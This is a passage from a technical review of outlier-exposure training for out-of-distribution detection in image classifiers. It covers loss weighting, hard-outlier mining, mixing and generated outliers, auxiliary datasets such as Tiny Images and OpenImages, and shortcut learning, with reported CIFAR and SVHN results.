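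These trends fit the formula. CIFAR-100 images look much like CIFAR-10 images, so a score that relies more on resemblance to the auxiliary outliers tends to accept them. Their poor fit to any single class is often the sign that they are out-of-distribution, and it affects the score more when λ is low.

With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, a higher λ improves the mean by 19 points. About 14 of those points come from two kinds of artificial noise. With the noise excluded, a higher λ lowers the mean from 57% to 49%, almost entirely because the network detects house numbers better. Detection of CIFAR-10 images hardly changes. λ probably matters more here because a 100-class network is less certain about its own test images. The threshold that accepts 95% of them is therefore low, and an outlier needs an almost uniform output to fall below it.

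The same pattern appears with a reject class. Raising λ from 0.1 to 2 increases the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 images from 52% to 59% for CIFAR-10, but lowers the mean FPR95 from 41% to 33% for CIFAR-100. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that 1 is a sensible default and that 2 tends to be too high for CIFAR-10. Their table supports 1 as a compromise, but 0.1 would be better for someone who mainly expects near outliers on a task like CIFAR-10.

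### When the two losses conflict

Accuracy barely moves in this ablation, but both CIFAR sets are balanced and have 50,000 training images. Smaller or less even datasets can suffer more. Let $g_{\text{in}}$ be the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the network's weights and $g_{\text{out}}$ that of the outlier loss. A small step of size η changes the classification loss by about

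$$-\eta\big(\lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\, g_{\text{in}}\cdot g_{\text{out}}\big)$$

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, and the classification loss rises once λ exceeds $\lVert g_{\text{in}}\rVert^2/\lvert g_{\text{in}}\cdot g_{\text{out}}\rvert$. At the start of fine-tuning, $g_{\text{in}}$ is small because the classifier has already learned its task, while $g_{\text{out}}$ is large. If their lengths are 1 and 10 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.2, the limit is 0.5. A lower learning rate doesn't change this limit, but it lets the classification gradient grow and counteract the outlier gradient before the classification loss rises much.

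Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, ran into this problem with a classifier for five conditions of apple leaves, trained on about 8,500 labelled images and 1,600 auxiliary outliers. A high λ combined with a high learning rate made the predictions collapse towards uniform on the leaves themselves. Training with outliers from the start, which had worked better for Hendrycks and colleagues on CIFAR-10, did not converge stably. Shah got stable results by fine-tuning a finished classifier at a lower learning rate, with a warm-up period for classification. Balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes, was then 93.6%, compared with 93.4% before outlier exposure. Shah found that the learning rate affected stability more than any other setting.

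Uneven class sizes are another risk. In *Optimizing Three Critical Factors for Practical and Effective OOD Detection Fine-tuning*, Choi, Chung and Jeong (2023) used a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 69.7%. They then added a loss term, which needs its own weight, to keep the network's predictions on labelled images close to those of a frozen copy from before fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 74.8%, above that of the original classifier. On the balanced CIFAR-100, outlier exposure lowered accuracy from 75.7% to 73.9%, and the extra term raised it only to 74.2%.

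Another option is to change the outlier loss so that it interferes less. Wu, Jiang and colleagues propose a method called ICE in their 2023 conference paper, *Towards In-Distribution Compatible Out-of-Distribution Detection*, to address their objection to the gradients of the uniform target. ICE replaces the last layer with a learned distance from the centre of each class. The loss pulls known images towards their own centre and pushes each outlier away from the nearest one. On CIFAR-10 with training from scratch, ICE reached 96.4% accuracy, against 94.9% for outlier exposure and 95.1% for ordinary training. The average FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted) fell from 4.0% to 3.3%. On CIFAR-100, ICE was more accurate than outlier exposure (77.7% against 75.8%) but accepted more outliers (35.0% against 31.8%).

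ICE changes both the architecture and the loss, so these results don't isolate the effect of the gradients. A closer test kept the ordinary architecture and used binary cross-entropy, which avoids those gradients. Accuracy was 95.8%, so part of the accuracy gain may come from avoiding them. FPR95 was 4.5%, slightly worse than with the uniform target. ICE also still requires choosing λ.

Wan and colleagues use softened targets, which also weaken the push on outliers, but their objective still includes the outlier weight, α.

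### Different weights for different outliers

A single λ gives every auxiliary outlier the same weight. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried giving more weight to outliers that were difficult for the network. Detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on noise and other images without plausible local detail.

Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, base the weight on how common an outlier's predicted class is. They first run a finished classifier on all auxiliary outliers and record the share $\rho_j$ that it assigns to each class j. They then give each outlier the value

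$$Z(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} p(j \mid x')\,\rho_j$$

and replace the outlier term of the energy loss with

$$Z(x')\,\max\big(0,\; m_{\text{out}} + \alpha Z(x') - E(x')\big)^2$$

The sign inside the brackets here follows the original energy loss. The paper prints the opposite sign, which would penalise outliers for having high energy.

Suppose the classifier assigns 40% of the auxiliary outliers to "truck" and 2% to "frog". An outlier confidently classified as a truck has Z = 0.4, and one confidently classified as a frog has Z = 0.02. The truck outlier gets 20 times the weight and a higher energy target, so that training corrects the most common mistakes most strongly. An exponent γ on the shares controls how much the weights differ, and γ = 0 makes them all equal.

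This method still needs tuning. Choi and colleagues kept λ at 0.1 in every task but varied α and γ widely. They set α to 5 for labelling the pixels of street scenes, 10 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100, and γ to 3 for street scenes and 0.025 for the balanced CIFAR-100. With γ = 0.025, the 20-fold difference in the example shrinks to about 8%, so the weights are almost equal again. The constant λ is also misleading. Z is around 1/K when outliers spread evenly over the classes, so with ten classes the outlier term has roughly a tenth of its former weight.

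### Limits instead of a weight

It can be easier to say how many false alarms a system can tolerate than to say what λ should be. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, build such limits into training. Their method, WOODS, uses unlabelled data collected while a classifier is in use, a mixture in which a share π are outliers and the rest are familiar inputs. It solves

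$$\min_\theta\; A_{\text{wild}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_{\text{in}}(\theta) \le 0.05, \quad L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \le \tau$$

where $A_{\text{wild}}$ is the share of unlabelled inputs that the detector accepts, $F_{\text{in}}$ the share of labelled inputs that it rejects, and $L_{\text{cls}}$ the classification loss. Katz-Samuels and colleagues set τ to twice the loss of the original classifier. The detector accepts inputs with negative energy, and training replaces the two shares with smooth approximations.

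The method doesn't require knowing which unlabelled inputs are outliers. The share of unlabelled inputs accepted is $(1-\pi)A_{\text{in}} + \pi A_{\text{out}}$, where $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ are the shares accepted among familiar inputs and outliers. The first limit keeps $A_{\text{in}}$ at 95% or more, so the main way to lower the total is to reject outliers.

To enforce the limits, WOODS adjusts the weights during training with the augmented Lagrangian method. The weight on the classification gradient is

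$$\max\big(0,\; v + \beta\,(L_{\text{cls}} - \tau)\big)$$

With v = 0.5, β = 2 and τ = 0.4, a loss of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.9, and a loss of 0.1 gives a weight of zero. After each epoch, the program raises v if the loss is above τ and lowers it if the loss is below. It also multiplies β by a constant, such as 1.5, if the loss exceeds τ by more than a set tolerance. The false-alarm limit has its own v and β. Dividing the objective by the classification weight shows the link with outlier exposure. The outlier loss then has a relative weight of one over the classification weight, and training finds this value automatically.

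Katz-Samuels and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100, mixing held-out CIFAR-100 images with the cleaned subset of 80 Million Tiny Images in different proportions. These are averages over the five test sets that come from other sources:

| Outliers in the unlabelled data | FPR95, outlier exposure | FPR95, energy margins | FPR95, WOODS | Accuracy, outlier exposure | Accuracy, WOODS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
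| 10% | 73.6% | 62.7% | 54.3% | 73.5% | 75.6% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 51.8% | 47.9% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 46.6% | 75.0% | 75.6% |

WOODS has a clear advantage when the outlier data contain many familiar images, which outlier exposure wrongly trains towards uniform outputs. With clean outliers, plain outlier exposure is slightly better on average, and the difference on house numbers is large, at 46% against 62%. The experiment therefore supports using WOODS with contaminated data, but gives little reason to prefer limits over a fixed λ when the outliers are clean, apart from a small gain in accuracy.

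*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) describes SCONE, which adds an energy margin to the first limit so that labelled inputs must stay well inside the accepted region. The margin is meant to protect familiar images under covariate shift. In a small MNIST experiment, accuracy on shifted digits rose from 88.1% with WOODS to 96.5% with SCONE.

Limits introduce new settings, and the adjustment can fail. In Shah's first attempt with WOODS, the β for false alarms grew past 20, the loss on unlabelled data dominated training, and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Each time the network broke the limit, the multiplier v overshot, which made β grow further. Shah fixed this by cutting the step size for v from 0.1 to 0.001, raising the false-alarm limit from 5% to 10%, and capping β at 5. Even then, WOODS had a lower AUROC than outlier exposure on all three test sets, for example 76% against 83% on flowers.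 But the comparison favoured outlier exposure, which received clean outliers, while about half of WOODS's unlabelled images were apple leaves.

### Choosing λ without the test outliers

Tuning λ on the test outliers, as Lee and colleagues did in 2017, makes detection look better than it would be in use, where the outliers are unknown. In the CIFAR-10 ablation, the best value is 0.1 for CIFAR-100 images, 1 for house numbers and 2 for faces. Taking the best result for each test set gives a mean FPR95 of 13.6%, lower than any of the five networks achieved. The same problem affects any other setting tuned this way. Choi, Chung and Jeong chose the difficulty of their auxiliary outliers by looking for the best detection performance, which they plotted on the same benchmark they used for their main results.

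Holding out part of the auxiliary data avoids this leak but rewards a network for recognising the source of the auxiliary outliers. In the ablation, the FPR95 on held-out images from the training source fell at every step, so validating on them would always lead to λ = 2, the worst value for CIFAR-100 images. Shah's validation outliers were 400 held-out images from the training source, so they had the same bias, although the three test sets stayed unseen.

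A defensible procedure would be:

1. Fix the learning rate, the number of epochs and the way the program averages the loss, since all of them change what λ means.
2. Decide how much accuracy the system can afford to lose. Measure it on held-out labelled images, for each class separately, and also on blurred or otherwise altered copies. Ordinary test accuracy can miss the loss of over 10% under covariate shift that *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found.
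3. Assemble validation outliers from several sources that appear in neither the auxiliary nor the test data. Damaged training images, as in the 2018 experiments, are easy to make but probably say little about near outliers. Photographs of related but unknown classes should therefore be among them.
4. Train with a few values, such as 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and at least three random seeds each. With ten-epoch fine-tuning, this takes 150 epochs, compared with 100 for the original CIFAR classifier.
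5. Discard the values that cost too much accuracy. Among the rest, choose by the results on near and far outliers, weighted by how often the system is likely to meet each and how much a miss would cost. If the differences are no larger than those between seeds, use 0.5 or 1.
6. Run the chosen network on the test outliers once, and report the validation results for every λ alongside the test result.

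## Which outside data teach the network most?

The safest auxiliary outliers are a large and varied collection of real images, prepared exactly like the training images. Variety seems to matter more than size, and 50,000 images are enough for a CIFAR classifier. Outliers close to the known classes can teach the network things that ordinary photographs don't, but concentrating on them can make obvious outliers harder to detect.

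### Size and diversity

Fine-tuning on CIFAR for ten epochs, with two outliers for every labelled image, uses about a million outliers, or around 1% of the 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried only 50,000 of those images, so that the network saw each one about 20 times, and detection hardly got worse. Some applications can't supply many outliers. In the example *AP-OOD* (2026) gives, recordings of machines running without defects are easy to collect, but the outlier set may have to be small.

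The results on variety are reported as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags. A detector that flags 80 of 100 outliers along with 20 familiar images has 80% precision and 80% recall. AUPR averages precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common outliers are. In these tests, one input in six was an outlier, so random guessing would score about 17%.

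A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an average AUPR of 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as auxiliary outliers. The average rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. In the main 2018 experiment, the average AUPR was 59.2% without outliers and 90.5% with Tiny Images as outliers.

Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so going from 10 classes to 30 also triples the number of images. Two other comparisons better separate the effect of variety from that of size. All 100 classes contain 50,000 images, as many as the reduced set of Tiny Images, but the AUPR levelled off about five points lower with them, though the averages may cover slightly different test sets. A CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its auxiliary outliers came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images but only ten classes.

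### Realism and giveaway details

Hendrycks and colleagues also added noise to training images and used the results as outliers. The classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. This is to be expected, because once the network recognises the noise, it can keep the outlier loss low by giving every noisy image a uniform output, without learning anything about what the images show.

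Real photographs can also contain details that give them away as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training failed merely because the outliers had been shrunk with a different resizing method from the one used for the labelled images. A binary discriminator separated the two training sets with 100% accuracy, and outlier exposure brought its outlier loss almost to the minimum, but neither generalised to the test outliers. Auxiliary outliers should therefore go through the same cropping and resizing as the labelled images. The same applies to text, where Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection significantly by preprocessing the outliers to look more like the training data.

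Taking the known classes and the outliers from the same collection should remove many of these differences, but it doesn't make detection easy. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plain outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 69% when both came from ImageNet.

It is less clear how much training on photographs helps with other kinds of images. In preliminary experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, training on Tiny Images raised the AUPR of an MNIST digit classifier from 94.2% to 97.0%. But in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with natural images as outliers improved on most tests with new classes, though not on handwritten digits. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that digits differ greatly from natural images.

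### Closeness to the known classes

Lee and colleagues used a two-dimensional example to argue for choosing outliers close to the labelled data. They drew two classes from Gaussian distributions and trained a small network with the uniform-output loss, using 100 random points as outliers. With outliers from a square 100 units wide, the network remained confident in large areas around the labelled data. With outliers from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only where there was labelled data and had low confidence throughout the rest of the larger square.

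The difference is due to density. The wide square has one outlier per 100 square units and the narrow one has one per 16, so the wide square would need 625 points to match the narrow one's density. The number of points needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, a box 2.5 times as wide needs about 9,500 times as many points for the same density, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions. Lee and colleagues therefore suggested placing outliers near the known data and relying on the network to give low confidence farther away too.

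Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2018 that giving extra weight to difficult outliers made noise slightly harder to detect, which is some reason for caution. Noise lacks the edges and textures of real photographs, and a network trained mainly on plausible images probably has less opportunity to learn that their absence is a warning sign. Close outliers also don't have to resemble the test outliers to help. The SVHN classifier's success with emojis after training on photographs suggested this for outliers in general.

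### Mining the pool for hard examples

Most images in a large pool are easy to reject and soon stop affecting the network. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, look for the useful ones. Their network has a reject class, and each epoch works as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 images at random from the pool.
2. Run the current network on them and sort them by reject probability, from lowest to highest. The images at the top of the list are the ones that the network is most likely to accept.
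3. Skip a fraction q of the list and take the next 100,000 images.
4. Train for one epoch on the labelled data and these outliers.

ATOM adds adversarial training to the simpler version, NTOM. In each batch, it alters half of the outliers with tiny pixel changes calculated to make the network treat them as in-distribution.

Skipping the hardest images sounds odd, but some of them aren't outliers. The Tiny Images contain near-duplicates of CIFAR images, and training on those would teach the network to reject its own classes. The table shows the average FPR95 of ATOM (the share of outliers accepted) for different values of q:

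| Share of the list skipped (q) | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 44.4% |
| 0.125 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 26.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.9% | 5.4% | 38.6% |

The hardest outliers work best for SVHN, whose house numbers have little in common with the images in the outlier pool. For the two CIFAR sets, it is better to skip some of the hardest ones. Chen and colleagues used separate validation images to choose q, the fraction of the pool to skip, and settled on 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100.

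On CIFAR-10, the FPR95 was 3.7% for outlier exposure, 1.9% for NTOM and 1.7% for ATOM. On CIFAR-100, it was 49.2%, 36.9% and 32.3%. NTOM and ATOM also replace the uniform target with a reject class, so these differences may not come from mining alone. A cleaner test is to replace ATOM's mined outliers with random ones while keeping the reject class and the adversarial training. This raises the FPR95 from 1.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.3% to 51.5% on CIFAR-100, so mining helped on these test sets, which contain house numbers, textures and scenes.

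The advantage mostly disappears on the harder tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, the published NTOM and ATOM networks averaged 8.2% and 7.8%, against 8.3% for outlier exposure. They were worse on near outliers. NTOM trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 29.6% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 26.1% for outlier exposure. When trained on CIFAR-100, it accepted 90.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79.8%. The architectures differ, so mining may not have caused the worse results, but it clearly isn't enough to solve the problem of near outliers.

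Chen and colleagues also prove that mining can help in a simplified setting. The in-distribution data follow a single Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, and the detector is a ball that should enclose them. Most of the auxiliary outliers are so far away that even a badly placed ball excludes them. A few are actually in-distribution points, so a well-placed ball is wrongly penalised for enclosing them. Keeping only the outliers at a moderate distance from the estimated centre removes most of both kinds. In one case, this reduces the number of in-distribution examples needed from roughly $d^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{d}$. For 10,000 dimensions, that is a drop from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. Real images don't form a single Gaussian, so these figures are a poor guide to how many photographs a classifier needs.

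POEM, a 2022 outlier-mining method, avoids relying on a single estimate of the boundary between in-distribution and outlier data. It repeatedly draws a boundary at random from those that are plausible given the data so far, then picks outliers near it. This way, it also finds outliers that it would miss if it used only the best estimate.

### Mixing outliers with training images

If a pool contains nothing close to the known classes, one can make close outliers by blending. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, combine a labelled image with an outlier and mix the training targets in the same proportion. Their method, MixOE, uses

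$$\tilde{x} = t\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-t)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = t\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-t)\,u$$

where $y_{\text{in}}$ gives the correct class a probability of 1, u is the uniform output and t is a random number between 0 and 1. In a classifier with 100 bird species, an image that is 60% cardinal and 40% teapot gets a target of 60.4% for "cardinal" and 0.4% for every other species. Confidence should therefore fall steadily on the way from a known image to an outlier. Another version pastes a rectangle from one image into the other instead of blending them.

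Zhang and colleagues tested MixOE on four datasets, covering types of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each dataset, they held out some types as near outliers and used the other three datasets as far outliers. They chose narrow classes because a new bird species is clearly a new class for a species classifier, whereas it is debatable whether a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on cats should reject a leopard. The auxiliary outliers were web photographs. After removing 491,000 images related to the four subjects, they had about 1.9 million left, and fine-tuning used at most 70,000 of these.

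The table gives the share of near outliers caught when the threshold accepts 95% of known images, averaged over three random choices of held-out types:

| Known classes | No outliers in training | Outlier exposure | MixOE (pasting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 21% | 20% | 29% |
| Cars | 56% | 52% | 69% |
| Butterflies | 33% | 31% | 40% |
| Birds | 22% | 21% | 27% |

Ordinary outlier exposure made near outliers slightly harder to detect in all four tasks, although it worked very well on far ones. For birds, it raised the share of far outliers caught from 69% to 98%. Mining the hardest outliers was worse, and lowered the share of near outliers caught by 3 points for aircraft, 5 for cars and 2 for birds compared with training without outliers. A plot of the networks' features suggests why. The web photographs surrounded the far outliers, but many held-out types lay close to the known classes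 or among them, where the pool had no images.

MixOE improved detection of both near and far outliers, though for birds it caught fewer far outliers than outlier exposure did (92%). It also raised accuracy by about one percentage point on average, possibly because mixtures that are mostly a known image act as extra training examples. Mixing known images only with each other also helped with near outliers, but by less, and it rarely helped with far ones. Even with MixOE, the classifiers missed most new aircraft, butterflies and birds.

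The matching targets are essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained on mixtures of known images and added ordinary outlier exposure as a separate loss term, accuracy fell by up to 10%. They attribute the drop to training the network toward very different targets on inputs with similar features.

### Generating boundary images

Lee and colleagues generated their close outliers with a GAN. With a generator G, and a second network V that estimates the probability that an image is real, the objective for a fixed classifier is

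$$\min_G\max_V\;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\log V(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-V(x))\big]$$

The first term, the outlier loss, pushes the generated images away from the dense regions of the training data. The other two terms are the standard GAN loss, and the last one keeps the images from moving too far.

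The generator and the classifier both minimise the first term of this objective, so the generator learns to produce images about which the classifier is already uncertain. The gradient of the outlier loss is close to zero for those images, so they change the classifier very little.

*Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018) reverses the generator's goal. The generator is trained to produce images unlike the training data that the classifier still labels confidently, and the classifier then learns to be uncertain about them. On handwritten characters, Lee's method generated what looked like complete characters, while this one generated well-defined fragments. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the reversal raised the AUROC by about 12% on average over three sets of test outliers.

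The other weakness is that the objective doesn't require the generated images to surround the known classes, so a generator can satisfy it with a few kinds of image and leave large parts of the boundary empty. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, attribute the GAN's weaker results to this lack of diversity.

Vernekar and colleagues start from the idea that real images of a class lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the number of pixels. They estimate that surface with a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs it. They make one kind of outlier by pushing each training image off the surface at a right angle, which mostly changes the background. They make a second kind by staying on the surface but moving out to the edge of the region that holds 95% of the training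 data, which changes the object itself. Every training image can produce outliers, so the method yields a varied set.

Vernekar and colleagues tested their method with MNIST digits as the known classes and handwritten letters as outliers. Its FPR95 (the share of letters accepted) was 1.6%, compared with 31.0% for Lee's method. Part of the improvement may come from the classifier, since they used a reject class instead of the uniform target. They tested only on small greyscale images.

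Hendrycks and colleagues compared GAN images with real ones on the CIFAR sets. They trained one network normally and another with Lee's GAN, then fine-tuned the second on the Tiny Images. FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers:

| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
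| No outliers | 32.3% | 88.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| GAN images | 37.3% | 89.6% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| GAN images, then real ones | 11.8% | 97.2% | 49.0% | 77.9% |

The GAN images raised the AUROC a little but made the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 worse, while the real images helped much more. The last network had already trained with the GAN, so the fall in FPR95 from 37.3% to 11.8% shows what real images add to GAN training and doesn't compare the two directly. But a similar network that never saw GAN images reached 9.5% in the main experiment, so the GAN probably contributed little. The GAN also had less favorable conditions than in its original test, because Hendrycks and colleagues kept the default settings, whereas Lee and colleagues had tuned theirs for each set of test outliers.

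### Synthetic features and diffusion models

Generating a list of a few hundred features is easier than generating a convincing image, so several methods create outliers inside the network. VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and draws outliers from its low-probability edge. In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang and colleagues object that features may not follow a Gaussian, especially when there are many classes, and mention reports that VOS struggles even with CIFAR-100. A later method, NPOS, assumes no particular distribution, according to *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). It finds training examples whose nearest neighbours are far away and samples new points around them.

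In *BootOOD*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) aim at near outliers and build them by mixing the features of two images from different known classes. They rely on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around the class average, and the averages end up equally far from a common centre and evenly spread around it. With ten classes, a point halfway between two averages is then two thirds as far from the centre as the averages are. A small extra output head learns to place the mixtures close to the centre, and another loss term keeps them from pointing towards any class. After training, the head is no longer needed, and a standard score such as softmax confidence detects outliers.

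On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet, BootOOD did better than both post-hoc scores and other training methods without real outliers. Wang and colleagues describe it as competitive with the best methods that use real outliers. Its main assumption is that new classes produce features between those of known classes. That is plausible for a new kind of truck, but a real image need not produce any particular mixture of known-class features.

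Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can turn such synthetic outliers into pictures. Dream-OOD (2023) samples points from the low-probability edge of each class in a space linked to text descriptions, then uses a text-to-image model to render them as photorealistic images. The classifier can train on these images like any other auxiliary outliers. However, generated images may still carry traces of the model that made them, and the resizing example of Bitterwolf and colleagues shows that a network can easily learn such a trace instead of the content.

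### Unlabelled data from deployment

A deployed system collects the kind of outliers it needs to detect, but they arrive mixed with familiar inputs. If outlier exposure treats the whole mixture as outliers, it also lowers the network's ideal confidence on familiar inputs. Suppose that 90% of the unlabelled images are familiar and λ = 1. At a typical familiar image, the density of supposed outliers is then 0.9 times that of the labelled data, so the probability of being in-distribution is 1/1.9, or 53%. The formula for the ideal output therefore limits the network's confidence to about 53%, even on the clearest images of its own classes. An ideal network would still be more confident in these images than in real outliers, but an actual network has to learn this smaller difference in confidence from contradictory examples.

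One remedy is to filter the mixture first. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes two methods, UDG and ETOOD, that group similar images and use the groups to pick out the familiar ones. UDG forms the groups with k-means clustering, and ETOOD uses optimal transport, which matches images to groups with the least total mismatch. Filtering is likely to fail most often on near outliers, because they end up in groups with known images. WOODS instead leaves the mixture as it is and limits false alarms on labelled data during training.

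### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

For years, most research on outlier exposure with CIFAR used the 80 Million Tiny Images. The creators of the dataset withdrew it in 2020, after Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu had drawn attention to offensive and prejudicial images in it. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced it with OpenImages, which they judged to be free of such problems as well as large, varied and realistic. They also tested published networks trained with the old set. The table compares the FPR95 (the share of outliers accepted) of outlier exposure for CIFAR-10:

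| Test outliers | Trained with Tiny Images | Trained with OpenImages |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Classrooms | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Smooth noise | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Faces | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.1% | 54.1% |
| The other outlier collection | 27.1% | 42.3% |
| Mean | 8.3% | 15.2% |

The second-to-last row uses a different collection in each column, because each network was tested on the one it had not trained on. Without that row, the means are 5.1% and 10.7%. Most of the remaining gap comes from CIFAR-100. The OpenImages network was also trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), but this probably doesn't explain the difference, since ordinary classifiers trained with and without it accepted similar shares of CIFAR-100 images (60% and 63%).

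A more likely cause is that both CIFAR sets were drawn from Tiny Images. A network trained on that collection had seen outliers from the same source as the CIFAR-100 test images, prepared in the same way. The older results on this pair probably overstated how well networks detect near outliers in general, and some of the apparent drop in performance after the switch comes from losing that advantage.

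With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the switch made almost no difference. The means were 34.9% with the Tiny Images and 35.0% with OpenImages, and OpenImages was slightly better on the five test sets that the two columns share (26.6% against 28.8%). Chen and colleagues got even better results with a version of ImageNet reduced to the size of CIFAR images, which lowered ATOM's average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 32.3% to 15.5%. However, their test sets included no near outliers from the other CIFAR set, and Bitterwolf and colleagues still consider finding an equally good replacement an open problem.

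## When does the network learn only to recognise the outside dataset?

The network learns only to recognise the outside dataset when it can tell the auxiliary outliers from the labelled data more easily by some other cue than by their content. The risk is greatest when all the outliers come from one narrow source. Such a network detects outliers from that source almost perfectly, but it detects other outliers little better than an ordinary classifier does, and sometimes worse.

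A network that has learned only to recognise the auxiliary source still does very well on new images from that source, so validation images from it don't reveal the problem. This differs from the usual kind of overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and fails on new ones from the same source.

### How a shortcut satisfies the loss

The network can minimise the outlier loss using any property that separates the two training sets, such as the added noise or the different resizing method in the earlier experiments. In images, this property could also be sharpness, compression artefacts or a typical texture, and in text it could be capital letters or sentence length.

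Suppose the labelled photographs are sharp and the auxiliary outliers are slightly blurred. A network can reach the same loss by giving low confidence to either blurred pictures or unknown objects, and blur is probably easier to learn. Once the network has learned to detect blur, the outliers contribute little to further training. With ten classes, the gradient on the top logit is 0.8 when the network gives an outlier 90% confidence, but only 0.01 when the confidence is 11%. Nothing then pushes the network to learn about content, so a sharp picture of an unknown object, such as a teapot, can still receive a confident prediction.

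*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that, in outlier exposure generally, the features that distinguish known from unknown inputs vary across outlier datasets, so a cue that works for one dataset may be useless for another.

The problem could also arise in driving systems that label every pixel of a street scene. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes methods that paste cut-out objects into street scenes and train on them as outliers. A network could learn to spot the pasted edges, which real obstacles don't have. The review notes that methods use different outlier datasets, and that little research examines how this choice affects the results.

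### House numbers as the only outliers

Lee and colleagues produced a clear example in 2017. They trained an SVHN classifier with CIFAR-10 images as auxiliary outliers, and a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as auxiliary outliers. The table gives the share of outliers caught when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images:

| Test outliers | SVHN classifier, no outliers in training | SVHN classifier, CIFAR-10 as outliers | CIFAR-10 classifier, no outliers in training | CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN as outliers |
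|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary source | 47.4% | 99.9% | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| Scenes | 46.3% | 100.0% | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The SVHN classifier learned to reject all the out-of-distribution images in the test. The CIFAR-10 classifier learned to reject house numbers but got slightly worse at rejecting other photographs, even though Lee and colleagues had images from every test set available for tuning. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 didn't reveal the problem, because it rose from 80.1% to 80.6%.

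Lee and colleagues' only explanation is that SVHN does not effectively cover the other outliers. Both results make sense if the network learns a boundary between the two datasets. Photographs of scenes and objects fall on the CIFAR-10 side because they resemble CIFAR-10 images much more than they resemble house numbers, so an SVHN classifier treats them as outliers while a CIFAR-10 classifier treats them as familiar. Detection is therefore easier when the known classes are narrow and the training outliers are varied than the other way round.

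Results with a reject class are consistent with this. Lee and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, with SVHN as the outside dataset, and used the reject probability as the score. It detected 99.6% of SVHN images but 0.0% of Tiny ImageNet images, scenes and noise. Its AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 5.2%, so in about 95% of comparisons it gave the Tiny ImageNet image a lower reject probability than the CIFAR-10 image. Softmax confidence after training towards a uniform output did less badly, with an AUROC of 31.8%. That confidence also depends on how clearly an image fits one class, which the network doesn't learn from the outliers.

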